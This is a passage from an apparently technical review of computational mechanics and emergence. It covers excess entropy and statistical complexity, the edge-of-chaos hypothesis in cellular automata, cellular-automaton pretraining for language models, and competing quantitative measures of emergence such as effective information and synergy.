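The two processes have different excess entropies. An observer who knows only how often each symbol occurs finds 0.918 bits of randomness per symbol in either process. In the golden mean process, knowing the previous symbol reduces this to the true value of 0.667, so $E = 0.918-0.667 = 0.252$ bits (calculated before rounding). In the even process, $h_\mu(L)$ falls much more slowly, through 0.918, 0.874, 0.792 and 0.770 for the first four values of $L$, because an observer who has seen only 1s cannot tell where the run began. The differences between $h_\mu(L)$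 and 0.667, summed over all $L$, give $E = 0.918$ bits.

| Process | Entropy rate $h_\mu$ | Statistical complexity $C_\mu$ | Excess entropy $E$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Period-2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Golden mean | 0.667 | 0.918 | 0.252 |
| Even | 0.667 | 0.918 | 0.918 |

A predictor has to store the same amount of information for the golden mean and even processes, but the processes differ in how much of that information can be recovered from future symbols. In the even process, the future symbols alone determine the current state, because the number of 1s before the next 0 is even in state A and odd in state B.

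In the golden mean process, if the next symbol is 0, the current state must be A. But two thirds of the time the next symbol is 1, which is equally likely to have come from A or B. Either way, the process is then in A, so later symbols give no more information about which state it came from. On average, the future symbols leave 2/3 of a bit of uncertainty about the current state.

*Information Accessibility and Cryptic Processes* (Mahoney, Ellison and Crutchfield, 2009) calls this hidden amount the crypticity. It equals $C_\mu - E$, which is $0.918-0.252=0.667$ bits for the golden mean process and zero for the even process. Excess entropy has been called "stored information", among other names, but using it to estimate the golden mean process's memory would give only a quarter of a bit, when optimal prediction needs almost four times as much. *Time's Barbed Arrow* (Crutchfield, Ellison and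 Mahoney, 2009) calls the gap between $C_\mu$ and $E$ a long-standing puzzle.

### Why no simpler model predicts as well

The first papers assumed without a full proof that the epsilon-machine was the best possible model. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) proved this in *Computational Mechanics* by comparing the causal states with every other way of sorting pasts into groups.

Causal states are provably optimal, meaning that no other grouping of pasts predicts the future better. The group a past belongs to is a summary of that past, and a summary can't contain more information about the future than the past itself does. Causal states lose none of that information because, by definition, every past in a state gives the same prediction.

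They then prove that the causal states are minimal, meaning that any other grouping of pasts that predicts equally well has at least as much statistical complexity. If a group contained pasts from two causal states, its prediction would be a mixture of two different predictions. A mixture has more entropy than its components have on average, so the grouping would predict less well than the causal states. Each group in an equally good grouping must therefore lie within a single causal state. The group then determines the causal state, so the groups have at least as much entropy as the states.

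In the golden mean process, for example, a model that remembers the last two symbols has the groups 01, 10 and 11, each with probability 1/3. It predicts as well as possible but stores $\log_2 3 = 1.585$ bits instead of 0.918, because it unnecessarily separates 01 from 11. Merging all three groups would reduce the memory to zero but raise the uncertainty about the next symbol from 0.667 to 0.918 bits.

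Finally, the causal states are unique. If a rival grouping of pasts predicts equally well and has the same complexity, its groups have no entropy once the causal state is known. Each causal state then corresponds to one group, so the rival is the epsilon-machine with different labels, except perhaps for pasts that have zero probability.

These theorems make $C_\mu$ a property of the process rather than of a particular model, which could contain useless states. The same proof gives the bound $E \le C_\mu$, because the past and future can't share more information than the causal state contains. But the theorems apply to predicting futures of every length. If two pasts lead to different predictions only after the tenth symbol, a model that predicts just nine symbols can merge them and store less. Quantum systems can also use less memory. Aguilar cites work in which a quantum model simulates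 Ising spin chains with long-range interactions using far less memory than the epsilon-machine.

### From data to a machine

The definitions use exact probabilities, while researchers have a finite record. The procedure in *Characterizing Agent-Based Model Dynamics via ε-Machines and Kolmogorov-Style Complexity* (2025) is typical. It starts by counting how often each symbol $a$ follows each history $h$ of length $L$, which gives the estimate

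$$\hat P(a\mid h) = \frac{N(h,a)}{N(h)}.$$

Longer histories always fit the record at least as well, so the procedure chooses the $L$ that minimises the Bayesian information criterion,

$$\mathrm{BIC}(L) = -2\log\mathcal L_L + k_L\log N,$$

where $\mathcal L_L$ is the probability that the fitted model gives to the data, $k_L$ is its number of free parameters and $N$ is the number of data points. It then builds a unifilar machine from the histories. This involves grouping histories with similar predictions and splitting any group in which the same next symbol leads to different groups.

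The length of the record limits how long the histories can be. A sequence of 10,000 binary symbols is too short to contain all 16,384 possible histories of 14 symbols. *Topological phase transition in chaotic optomechanical systems* (2026) therefore keeps $L$ below the logarithm of the number of data points, with the alphabet size as the base. The practical limit is lower, because reliable estimates need many examples of each history.

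With three-symbol histories, the even process would produce these estimates if the counts were exact:

| History | Chance that the next symbol is 1 | State |
|---|---|---|
| 000, 100, 110, 011 | 1/2 | A |
| 001, 101 | 1 | B |
| 111 | 3/4 | A or B, equally likely |

The two true states are visible, but the history 111 looks like a third state and makes up one-third of the record. This happens because the observer can't tell where the block of 1s began. Longer histories reduce the problem, since thirteen 1s in a row account for only about 1% of the record. A unifilar machine avoids the problem because it is in state A once a single 0 has appeared, and following its transitions then gives the correct state however long the next run of 1s is.

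Researchers have applied such methods to dripping taps, and *Temporal Memory in Repeating Fast Radio Bursts* (2026) reconstructs machines from the waiting times between flashes of radio waves. Crutchfield describes using epsilon-machines to work out, from X-ray scattering alone, how the layers of disordered crystals stack. The crystal's layers take the place of symbols in time, and the result includes an estimate of how many preceding layers each layer depends on.

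### How much data is enough?

Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) expected reconstruction methods to find the true machine given unlimited data, but they had no general theory of the errors these methods make with limited data. Wieczyński (2026) gives a partial answer in *Identifiability of finite-state ε-machines from finite summaries*, showing that the exact probabilities of fairly short blocks are enough to identify many finite machines. For example, the probabilities of six-symbol blocks distinguish the even process from every other machine in which a word of at most two symbols can reveal each state and the next symbol's probabilities differ between states. The result does not establish how many observations it takes to estimate those probabilities.

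Estimation is hardest when two states make nearly the same prediction. Take a sequence in which each symbol repeats the one before it with probability $r$, as happens in a single line of Ising spins with no external field. At $r=0.5$ this is a fair coin with zero complexity. At $r=0.51$ the last symbol matters slightly, so there are two equally common causal states and $C_\mu$ is 1 bit. Yet the entropy rate falls only from 1 to 0.9997 bits per symbol, and the excess entropy is only 0.0003 bits. With 1,000 symbols, the estimate of $r$ has a standard error of 0.016, which is too large to distinguish this sequence from fair coin flips. Selecting two states with the Bayesian criterion would typically take about 25,000 symbols.

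Statistical complexity can thus jump by one bit between two processes that behave almost identically. A line of spins has no phase transition at any temperature above zero, so the jump is a property of the measure. A sudden rise in $C_\mu$ is therefore weak evidence of a sudden change in the system unless other quantities, such as $E$ or $h_\mu$, also change.

The theorems also assume stationarity, and Shalizi and Crutchfield saw no clear way to extend the theory to processes whose statistics drift. A neural network's statistics drift during training, so the theory applies more naturally to the data the network learns to predict, or to the network's behaviour once its weights are fixed.

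### Infinitely many states

Some simple mechanisms have epsilon-machines of infinite size. Wieczyński notes that the epsilon-machine is minimal only among unifilar models. A hidden Markov model, in which hidden states change at random and emit symbols, need not be unifilar. The observer then can't always tell which hidden state the model is in, and can only keep a belief state, which assigns a probability to each hidden state. Every new symbol can produce a belief state that has not occurred before. Crutchfield describes a model that has only four hidden states but an uncountable, fractal set of causal states.

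The statistical complexity is then infinite, but one can still measure how quickly it grows as the observer distinguishes belief states more finely. This rate is finite and differs between processes. Another approach is to apply the method twice. At the onset of chaos in one well-studied family of systems, the machine has an infinite but orderly list of causal states, and Crutchfield obtains a finite description by grouping these states according to what follows them. He treats an infinite statistical complexity as the sign that a new level of description is needed.

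The number of states needed to predict a process can also depend on which sequences of actions will occur. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) describes an environment with one hidden bit. One action resets the bit at random and another leaves it alone. After either action, the observer gets a noisy reading of the bit. If each reading is right 80% of the time, one reading after a reset makes the observer 80% sure of the bit, two that agree make it 94%, and three that agree make it 98.5%. An agent could leave the bit alone for ever, so a model that covers every possible sequence of actions needs infinitely many states. But if a controller always resets the bit after at most three readings, only a few belief states occur, and a finite machine is enough to predict the readings.

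### What the observer chooses to record

Causal states depend on the symbols that an observer records. Suppose an observer of the golden mean process records, for each pair of neighbouring symbols, 0 if both are 1s and 1 if either is a 0. The sequence 1101110 becomes 011001. Every isolated 0 in the original belongs to two pairs, so the 1s in the new record come in even blocks, and the record is the even process. The mechanism, entropy rate and statistical complexity are unchanged, but the excess entropy rises from 0.252 to 0.918 bits. Other choices change the statistical complexity too. If the period-2 sequence is recorded two symbols at a time, it becomes 01, 01, 01…, which has one causal state and therefore zero statistical complexity.

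Crutchfield accepted this dependence early. In *The Calculi of Emergence* (1994), he calls defining structure an "inherently subjective" though essential activity, but he argues that his theory requires fewer choices than its rivals. Other measures also require a choice of model, such as a class of equations or computer programs, and can mislead when that choice is wrong. In computational mechanics, the data determine the states once the symbols are fixed. *What Is a Macrostate?* likewise describes causal states relative to the chosen observables, as the coarsest grouping of histories that still predicts those observables optimally. Two researchers can therefore compare complexities only if they have recorded the same observables.

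### In what sense the states are causal

Shalizi and Crutchfield state that they use "causal" in an extremely weak sense, taken from David Hume, in which one kind of event causes another if the second always follows the first. They replace "always" with a fixed set of probabilities for what follows. By this definition, a falling barometer would count as a cause of storms, although pushing its needle down by hand does not bring rain. An epsilon-machine built from barometer readings could predict the weather as well as those readings allow and still mispredict the effect of pushing the needle.

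The epsilon-transducer, a related construction, comes closer to representing interventions. It has inputs as well as outputs, and it puts two histories in the same state only if they give the same predictions under every possible sequence of future inputs. If an experimenter can set the inputs freely, these are predictions about the effects of the experimenter's actions. In the hidden-bit example, the small machine fitted to the controller's own behaviour is optimal as long as the controller stays in control, but it has no state for a fourth reading. As Baltieri and colleagues point out, a compact model learned from one pattern of behaviour may describe the environment and that behaviour together, and may not describe how the environment would respond to other behaviour.

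## Whether computation is richest between order and chaos

A series of fair coin tosses and an unchanging sequence both have zero statistical complexity, which suggests that the most structured processes lie somewhere between perfect randomness and perfect order. Around 1990 several researchers proposed the stronger claim that systems compute best at the transition between ordered and chaotic behaviour, the "edge of chaos", and that evolution tends to bring them there.

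### The logistic map

The best case for the idea comes from the logistic map, which turns a number $x$ between 0 and 1 into a new one:

$$x_{n+1} = r\,x_n(1-x_n).$$

The control parameter $r$ determines how $x$ behaves when the map is applied repeatedly. At $r=3.3$, $x$ settles into alternating between 0.48 and 0.82. At $r=3.5$ it cycles through four values, and at $r=3.56$ through eight. As $r$ increases, the doublings come closer together until the period becomes infinite at about $r=3.57$. Above this value, $x$ behaves chaotically, except in some ranges of $r$ where it is periodic again.

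Suppose an observer writes 1 when $x$ is above one half and 0 otherwise. A record with period $p$ has $p$ equally common causal states, so its statistical complexity is $\log_2 p$ bits, or 1, 2 and 3 bits for the three values of $r$ above. At $r=4$ the record is statistically the same as a series of fair coin tosses, so its complexity is zero. Crutchfield and Young showed in 1989 that statistical complexity becomes infinite at the onset of chaos. In *Dynamics, Computation, and the "Edge of Chaos"*, Mitchell, Crutchfield and Hraber describe this as an abrupt jump in the class of machine needed to model the record, because no finite number of states is enough.

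The tent map, a relative of the logistic map made of two straight lines, shows how complexity falls again on the chaotic side. At certain values of its control parameter, $x$ visits $2^n$ bands in a fixed order but moves chaotically within them. The record then contains one fair coin toss in every $2^n$ symbols, and the rest is predictable. The entropy rate is $h_\mu = 2^{-n}$ and the excess entropy is $n$ bits, so

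$$E = -\log_2 h_\mu .$$

With eight bands, for example, the record has an eighth of a bit of randomness per symbol and 3 bits of memory. The memory grows by one bit each time the randomness halves.

Memory in this sense does not show that the map can do anything useful with it.

### No universal peak

In *The Organization of Intrinsic Computation*, Feldman, McTague and Crutchfield (2008) plotted excess entropy against entropy rate for several families of systems to test whether all systems follow the same curve of complexity against randomness. If they did, the logistic map's peak would reflect a general law.

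| Family | Where excess entropy is greatest |
|---|---|
| Logistic map | At the onset of chaos, where the entropy rate is zero |
| Two-dimensional Ising magnet | Near the critical temperature, at about 0.57 bits of entropy per spin |
| Line of spins that favour opposite directions | In perfectly ordered patterns; the maximum falls as randomness rises |
| 1,000 randomly chosen cellular automata | At low randomness, with no peak in between |
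| Epsilon-machines with up to five states | At several entropy rates from 0 to 0.8 |

The last row shows most clearly why there can be no universal curve. A process that repeatedly produces four fair coin tosses followed by a 1 has an entropy rate of 0.8 bits per symbol, close to the maximum of 1. An observer must still keep track of which of the five positions comes next, so the process has an excess entropy of $\log_2 5 = 2.32$ bits. A fixed sequence that repeats every five symbols has the same excess entropy but an entropy rate of zero. Structure and randomness can therefore vary independently, and the location of any peak depends on the family of systems and how the researcher samples it.

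### Langton's lambda

Christopher Langton looked for the edge of chaos in cellular automata, the class of systems that includes the Game of Life. The simplest kind is a row of cells, each 0 or 1. If a cell's next state depends on itself and its two neighbours, there are eight possible neighbourhoods, and a rule is a list of eight outputs. There are 256 such rules, called the elementary cellular automata. Stephen Wolfram sorted automata into four classes by their typical behaviour: uniform (I), periodic (II), chaotic (III) and complex (IV). Class IV automata produce long-lived local structures like gliders.

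Langton's parameter $\lambda$ is the fraction of entries in the list that differ from one chosen "quiescent" state. For two-state automata with 0 as the quiescent state, it is the fraction of outputs that are 1. Langton sampled rules at increasing values of $\lambda$ and found that average behaviour went from fixed to periodic, then complex, then chaotic. He proposed that rules capable of complex computation are most likely to lie near the critical value $\lambda_c$ where chaos begins. He reasoned that computation needs both memory and communication, which can extend over long times and distances only near such a transition.

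But $\lambda$ is a poor guide to how any particular rule behaves. Elementary rules 30 and 204 both have $\lambda = 1/2$, yet rule 30 is chaotic and rule 204 keeps every cell in its initial state for ever. Langton intended $\lambda$ for larger rule tables, but a two-state rule that changes nothing has $\lambda = 1/2$ however large its table. Some researchers still use $\lambda$ to label rules. *CellARC* (2025), a reasoning test built from automata, classes rules with $\lambda$ between 0.4 and 0.5 as "edge of chaos" and those above 0.5 as chaotic.

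Several studies from the early 1990s reported a sharp transition in complexity among two-dimensional automata. Feldman and colleagues attribute this transition to the studies' methods. The studies measured only single cells and neighbouring pairs, and they varied one parameter instead of sampling all rules evenly, which favoured the more complex rules.

### Packard's experiment and its repetition

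In 1988 Norman Packard tested whether evolution would produce rules near the critical values. He used a genetic algorithm, which scores a population of candidate rules, discards the worst and replaces them with altered combinations of the rest. The task was density classification, in which every cell should end as 1 if more than half the cells start as 1, and as 0 otherwise. Each cell's next state depended only on its own state and those of three neighbours on either side, so distant parts of the row had to exchange information. After 100 generations, the rules clustered around $\lambda = 0.24$ and $0.83$, close to Packard's estimates of the two critical values, 0.25 and 0.80. He concluded that evolution favours rules at the edge of chaos when a task requires complex computation.

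In *Revisiting the Edge of Chaos*, Mitchell, Hraber and Crutchfield (1993) repeated the experiment with 30 runs of 100 rules each, on a ring of 149 cells. Their rules ended up clustered around 0.43 and 0.57, and none were near either critical value.

The symmetry of the task explains why good rules should have $\lambda$ near 1/2. Swapping every 0 and 1 in the starting row should also swap the answer. If a rule has $\lambda$ below 1/2, more neighbourhoods lead to 0 than to 1, so the rule will reduce the number of 1s in some rows where 1s are the majority. If the 1s then become the minority, the rule is likely to give the wrong answer. The reverse applies above 1/2. The best rule that Mitchell and colleagues tested has $\lambda$ of exactly 1/2 and scored about 0.98, while no evolved rule scored above 0.95. Péter Gács, Georgy Kurdyumov and Leonid Levin had designed it for another purpose.

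However, rules can cluster near $\lambda = 1/2$ without selection. Each rule in this experiment has 128 outputs, and about 16 million times as many rules have $\lambda = 1/2$ as have $\lambda = 1/4$. When Mitchell and colleagues turned selection off, random changes moved most of the population towards 1/2 within ten generations.

Selection did produce the two peaks, which appeared after about generation 35. Rules in the lower peak turned most cells to 0 but expanded any sufficiently large block of 1s, which served as a sign that 1s were in the majority. Rules in the upper peak did the same with 0s and 1s swapped. Both strategies treat 0s and 1s differently, although the task is symmetric between them, and both performed worse on longer rows.

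Mitchell and colleagues could not explain why Packard's results were different. They added a mechanism to keep the population diverse, as Packard had done, but it made little difference. Their experiment removes the main evidence that evolution moves rules toward $\lambda_c$, but it does not show that the edge of chaos is never useful, because the task itself determines the best $\lambda$ in this case.

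### Computing with particles

The rule by Gács, Kurdyumov and Levin solves the task in a more interesting way than by expanding blocks. A cell in state 0 takes the majority value among itself and its first and third neighbours to the left. A cell in state 1 does the same with its neighbours to the right. Where a block of 1s lies to the left of a block of 0s, a checkerboard appears and spreads by one cell per step in both directions:

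```
1 1 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 0 0
1 1 1 1 1 0 1 0 0 0 0 0
1 1 1 1 0 1 0 1 0 0 0 0
1 1 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 0 0
```

The boundary stays still where 0s lie to the left of 1s. On a ring with one block of 0s and one block of 1s, the checkerboard expands into both blocks at the same speed, so the shorter block disappears first. If that is the block of 0s, the checkerboard then touches the far end of the block of 1s. From there, the 1s advance into the checkerboard at three cells per step, overtake its other edge and fill the ring. The movement of the boundaries amounts to a comparison of the two blocks' lengths, although each cell's update depends on only a few neighbours.

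Crutchfield and Mitchell reported in 1995 that a genetic algorithm had occasionally evolved rules with this kind of strategy. They called the boundaries particles because the boundaries travel at fixed speeds, carry information across the row and produce definite results when they collide. They called the process emergent computation because nothing in the rule table refers to particles or counting, and no central controller coordinates the cells. The process is also emergent in the sense of compressibility, since a list of particles and their positions can replace the states of all 149 cells.

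Mitchell and colleagues describe a method by James Hanson and Crutchfield that filters out an automaton's background patterns. The method sometimes reveals particles in behaviour that looks completely random, so an automaton that looks chaotic may still support computation.

### Training language models on automata

Interest in the edge of chaos revived when researchers began to use automata as training data. In *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024) trained copies of GPT-2, a small language model, each to predict a different elementary automaton. They then froze each network except for its input and output layers, which they trained on new tasks. If a network learned a new task quickly, the frozen part had presumably acquired something useful from its automaton.

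They measured each automaton's complexity by the number of distinct substrings in its output (Lempel–Ziv complexity). Higher complexity correlated with faster learning of an easy puzzle about coloured shapes (0.73), a harder version (0.39) and the game of Nim (0.63), and with more accurate prediction of chess moves (0.44). Shuffling the automaton's time steps before training made networks much slower to learn the easy puzzle, so the order of the steps mattered as well as the patterns in each row.

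Zhang and colleagues chose the training data, so differences between the networks can be attributed to the automata. The correlations do not establish that complexity caused those differences, because automata differ in many other ways, and on the harder puzzle complexity accounts for only about 15% of the variation. They also do not establish a "sweet spot" between order and chaos, which would require performance to fall again at the chaotic end. Lempel–Ziv complexity is highest for random sequences, so a positive correlation means that networks generally did better when trained on more random-looking data.

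Zhang and colleagues' evidence for that fall is the poor results of a few chaotic rules, including 105, 146 and 150, which they suggest are too random to learn from. But rule 150 is highly structured. A cell's next state is 1 if an odd number of the three cells in its neighbourhood are 1. The same formula gives its state 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps ahead if the two neighbours are replaced by the cells that many places away on either side. Such odd-or-even rules are often hard for networks to learn, which could explain the poor results without randomness. The paper also cites the 1993 work of Mitchell and colleagues as support for the edge-of-chaos hypothesis, although their results count against the hypothesis.

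*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) separates structure from randomness more carefully by measuring epiplexity, the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. Language models that learned to predict the result of running a cellular automaton for 48 steps extracted little structure from the periodic rule 15 and none from the chaotic rule 30, but much from rule 54, which is in Wolfram's class IV. This fits the idea that computation is richest between order and chaos, but the experiment covers only three rules and does not test whether the structure is useful for anything else.

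### Does it help with language?

Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, applied the idea to larger models. They generated grids of 12 by 12 cells, each cell with ten possible states, using a different random neural network as the rule for each sequence. They trained models with up to 3 billion weights on 164 million tokens of this data before training them on text. This typically reduced perplexity, the exponential of the loss, by 4–6% compared with training only on text.

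Lee and colleagues also varied the complexity of the automata, measured by how far a standard program could compress the data they produced. For web text, the best training data came from the least compressible group tested, which shrank to no less than 50% of its original size. For computer code, the best group shrank to 30–40%. Code is more compressible than web text, so the best training data may be about as complex as the target, in which case no single level of complexity would be best for every target.

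Useful training data does not have to come from automata, either. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) found that data from the same kind of automata raised the average score of 3-billion-weight models on ten language tests by 1.2 points, while sequences of matching brackets raised it by 1.3. Another artificial task, removing duplicates from a list, lowered it by 7.2. They think the helpful tasks teach a model to retrieve information from a specific earlier position, such as the bracket that a later one closes. On this account, the data's usefulness does not come from being between order and chaos.

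The gain may also depend on the network's starting values. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) reproduced one of Lee and colleagues' experiments and found a 5.4% improvement in perplexity. They then reduced the size of the random numbers that initially represent each token. This alone improved the text-only model by 9.0%, and the automata no longer gave any advantage. When the extra computation for automata was not counted, they helped with only 50 or 100 million tokens of text available, but not with a billion. When both methods used the same amount of computation, automata never gave a lower loss than training only on text, even if that meant repeating the same text.

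Yamaguchi and colleagues trained a comparison model on ordinary text for the same number of extra steps, and it improved little, so extra training does not explain their result. However, they did not vary the initial weights. Lee and colleagues did not vary them either when comparing complexity levels, so the different optima for text and code may also depend on the initial weights.

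## Measuring emergence by coarse-graining

For Krakauer and colleagues, emergence requires a coarse-graining that shortens a system's description and still predicts its behaviour, but even a handful of thrown gravel meets this requirement. Since the 1990s, researchers have proposed stricter criteria, most of which yield a number. These criteria give conflicting results even for systems small enough to work through by hand.

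### Patterns that the system itself uses

In *The Calculi of Emergence*, Crutchfield starts from the intuition that emergence means something new has appeared, and asks for whom it is new. Often it is new only for an outside observer, which he calls pattern formation. For example, a particle that wanders at random without crossing its own path traces a fractal, but nothing in its motion depends on the fractal. Crutchfield adds that scientists once denied there were patterns in the Belousov–Zhabotinsky reaction, a chemical mixture that produces travelling waves, and that the experiments did not change when scientists accepted the patterns. Such an observer is like a radio operator who treats any signal missing from a codebook as noise.

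In intrinsic emergence, the system itself uses the pattern that emerges. Crutchfield's example is the price in an efficient market, which arises from the traders' decisions and then guides their next ones. The travelling boundaries in an evolved cellular automaton would qualify only if we count the genetic algorithm as part of the system, since it keeps a rule because the rule's boundaries lead to the right answer.

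An observer inside the system has limited memory and has to predict its surroundings from its own measurements. Crutchfield describes how such an observer could discover a kind of pattern that its present models cannot express. The observer starts with the raw record of its measurements, which keeps growing. If the record has period 3, a tree of its possible three-symbol sequences is a complete and finite model. If the record is partly random, the tree grows exponentially with the length of the sequences, but a machine with a few causal states may be enough. If the machine also keeps growing as the observer uses more data, the observer should look for regularities among the machine's states and make those the states of a new kind of model.

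This happens with the logistic map at the onset of chaos, where the number of causal states is infinite. Crutchfield found that the strings of symbols between the machine's branching points follow a simple rule for updating two strings, A and B. At each step, the new A is two copies of the old B, and the new B is the old B followed by the old A.

| Step | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 11 | 10 |
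| 2 | 1010 | 1011 |
| 3 | 10111011 | 10111010 |

A finite machine that can store and copy strings therefore replaces one with infinitely many states. Crutchfield calls this step innovation and says it should happen when the model's complexity approaches the observer's capacity. An observer that never takes this step will keep treating some regular part of its surroundings as random.

The procedure doesn't produce a general measure of emergence. Crutchfield considers combining the level reached and the complexity at that level into one number, but rejects this because classes of machine have no single order from weaker to stronger. He also accepts that no procedure guarantees the discovery of the new element, such as the copying of strings.

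### Prediction per bit of memory

Cosma Shalizi and Cristopher Moore propose a numerical criterion in *What Is a Macrostate?* They define the predictive efficiency of a process as

$$\frac{E}{C_\mu},$$

the excess entropy divided by the statistical complexity. It is the fraction of the stored information that affects the future. One set of variables emerges from another if it is a coarse-graining of the other and has a higher predictive efficiency.

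Their example is a cubic centimetre of argon at fixed temperature and pressure. Its internal energy is the only large-scale quantity that still fluctuates, and specifying it takes 33.3 bits. Over a millisecond, 4.4 bits of new uncertainty arise, which leaves 28.9 bits useful for prediction and an efficiency of $28.9/33.3 = 0.87$. Specifying the state of every molecule takes $6.6\times10^{20}$ bits, and about half of them are useless for prediction after a nanosecond, so the efficiency is about 0.5. On this definition, thermodynamics emerges from the motion of molecules because the large-scale description is more efficient.

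The two figures use time steps that differ by a factor of a million. Shalizi and Moore point out that equal steps would favour the energy even more. With nanosecond steps the energy's efficiency would be almost 1, and with millisecond steps the molecules' efficiency would be almost zero. The conclusion is safe for argon, but the numbers depend heavily on the time step.

The definition also applies only to variables that are their own causal states, meaning that their present values contain everything in their past that helps predict their future. Without this condition, relabelling a process could count as emergence. For example, recording the golden mean process in overlapping pairs turns it into the even process and raises $E/C_\mu$ from 0.27 to 1, although the new record discards almost nothing. The condition excludes this case because the symbols of the even process are not its causal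 states, since a 1 can occur in the middle of a block or at its end.

Some coarse-grainings lower the efficiency, an effect Crutchfield has called "submergence". In *Causal Architecture, Complexity, and Self-Organization in Time Series and Cellular Automata*, Shalizi distinguishes emergence, which is a relation between two descriptions of the same system, from self-organisation, which he defines as a rise over time in statistical complexity that a system brings about by itself.

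### Effective information

Predictive efficiency depends on what a system does when left alone, whereas effective information depends on what it would do if someone set its state. *When the map is better than the territory* (2016) traces effective information to work by Giulio Tononi in 2001. Erik Hoel and colleagues built a theory of causal emergence on it in 2013, which Hoel revised in *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025).

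To calculate effective information, suppose that an experimenter puts a system into each of its $n$ states equally often and records the next state each time. If $c$ is the state chosen and $E$ the state that follows, then

$$\mathrm{EI} = H(E) - \frac1n\sum_c H(E\mid c).$$

The first term measures how varied the outcomes are, and the second measures how much of that variety is due to chance. In the original theory, causal emergence occurs when some coarse-graining has more effective information than the full description.

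Suppose a system has four states. From states 1, 2 and 3 it moves to any of those three with equal probability, and it never leaves state 4. If the experimenter chooses all four states equally often, all four outcomes are equally common, so $H(E)$ is 2 bits. States 1 to 3 each leave $\log_2 3 = 1.585$ bits of uncertainty about the outcome and state 4 leaves none, so the average uncertainty is $\tfrac34\times1.585 = 1.189$ bits. The effective information is $2-1.189 = 0.81$ bits.

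Merging states 1 to 3 into one state, M, leaves two states, M and 4, that always lead back to themselves. Setting the system to each state half the time gives two equally common outcomes, with no uncertainty about which state follows which. The effective information is therefore 1 bit, 0.19 bits more than in the four-state description, because the random movement among states 1 to 3 no longer counts.

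The main objection is that the whole gain comes from changing how often the experimenter chooses each state. With equal frequencies, the experimenter puts the system into state 4 a quarter of the time in the four-state description but half the time in the two-state description. If the experimenter chooses state 4 half the time and each of the others a sixth of the time, the four-state description also has exactly 1 bit. If the experimenter chooses M three quarters of the time, the two-state description has only 0.81 bits. The same is true beyond this example, because merging states cannot increase mutual information when the frequencies stay the same.

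Hoel replies that causal analysis at each level has to give equal weight to that level's own states. Otherwise, to work out how a light switch affects a bulb, we would have to weight their positions by the number of atoms in each. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) adds that setting each state equally often gives the most informative set of interventions. These are reasonable grounds for using equal frequencies at either level, but it is still difficult to compare two levels under different sets of interventions.

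In *Causal Emergence*, Eberhardt and Lee (2022) argue that interventions on Hoel's merged states can also be ambiguous. Setting the system to M doesn't specify which of the three states it enters. This is harmless here because all three have the same effects, but it matters when a merged state contains states with different effects. They also show that ignoring some variables and then merging states can give a different result from merging first.

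Despite these objections, researchers have applied the measure to large data sets. The review *Emergence: from physics to biology, sociology, and computer science* (2025) describes Klein and colleagues' study of protein interactions in over 1,800 species. The study found that causal emergence was generally greater in multicellular organisms than in single-celled ones.

### The 2025 revision

Hoel bases the revised theory on sufficiency, how reliably a cause produces its effect, and necessity, how far the effect depends on that cause. The temperature of a room is necessary for a thermostat to read 20 °C, for example, while the exact positions of the air molecules are not, because countless other arrangements would give the same reading. For a whole system, the corresponding quantities are

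$$\text{determinism} = 1-\frac{\frac1n\sum_c H(E\mid c)}{\log_2 n},\qquad \text{degeneracy} = 1-\frac{H(E)}{\log_2 n}.$$

Degeneracy is high when many states lead to the same outcomes. Effective information equals determinism minus degeneracy, multiplied by $\log_2 n$. The revision drops the $\log_2 n$ factor. The remaining difference is 0.41 for the four-state description and 1 for the two-state one, so causal emergence is now 0.59.

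The old measure also missed cases of emergence that seem just as clear. For example, eight states might form two groups of four, with random movement inside each group and none between them. Effective information is 1 bit before and after merging each group into one state, so the original theory detects no emergence. Because the groups are equal in size, giving the two merged states equal weight is the same as giving the eight original states equal weight, so merging doesn't change the frequencies. Under the revised measure, merging raises the score from 1/3 to 1.

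Hoel also divides the gain among levels. Merging states 1 and 2 of the four-state system raises the score by 0.17, from 0.41 to 0.58, and adding state 3 to the merged group raises it by another 0.42, to 1. The entropy of the two steps' shares of the gain, which Hoel calls emergent complexity, is 0.87 bits out of a possible 1. It would be zero if one step had contributed the whole gain.

The revised measure can detect emergence without equal frequencies, which answers part of the objection. If the experimenter puts the four-state system into state 4 half the time at both levels, the score still rises, from 0.5 for the four-state description to 1 for the two-state one. But both descriptions then have 1 bit of mutual information, and the score doubles only because the calculation divides that bit by $\log_2 4 = 2$ for the first and $\log_2 2 = 1$ for the second. The revised measure is therefore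 closer to causal information per bit of description, which is related to predictive efficiency.

Both versions give zero if each state leads with certainty to its own distinct next state, because coarse-graining then has no uncertainty to remove. Hoel accepts this but replies that few causal models in science work that way.

### Information that no part has alone

Fernando Rosas, Pedro Mediano and colleagues proposed a different measure in 2020 for systems with several parts. It depends on synergy, the information that the parts provide together but none provides alone. Under this measure, a feature of the whole is causally emergent if it has "predictive power beyond individual components", a phrase quoted in *Emergence: from physics to biology, sociology, and computer science*.

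Parity under rule 150, which makes a cell 1 when its three-cell neighbourhood has an odd number of 1s, is an example. Take a ring of ten cells, each starting as 0 or 1 at random. Each 1 counts towards three cells in the next row, and because three is odd, the total number of 1s stays odd if it starts odd and even if it starts even. The present parity therefore determines the next parity, giving 1 bit of information about it. Any single cell gives no information about the next parity, because the other nine are equally likely to make the total odd or even.

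Hoel objects that measures built on mutual information depend on how varied the observed states are, as well as on the mechanism. If every run started from the same row, the next parity would be certain, so the present parity would provide zero bits about it, even though the rule had not changed. This is a weakness in a measure of causation, but it matters less if the aim is to describe what a system does in its usual conditions.

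### When a level is closed

The criteria so far indicate that a higher level exists but don't specify what happens there. In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas and colleagues define three ways in which a coarse-grained process can be self-contained. Let $X$ be the detailed process and $Z$ a coarse-graining of it, so that the present state of $X$ determines that of $Z$.

$Z$ is **informationally closed** if its own past predicts its future as well as the detailed past does:

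$$I[\overleftarrow{Z};\overrightarrow{Z}] = I[\overleftarrow{X};\overrightarrow{Z}].$$

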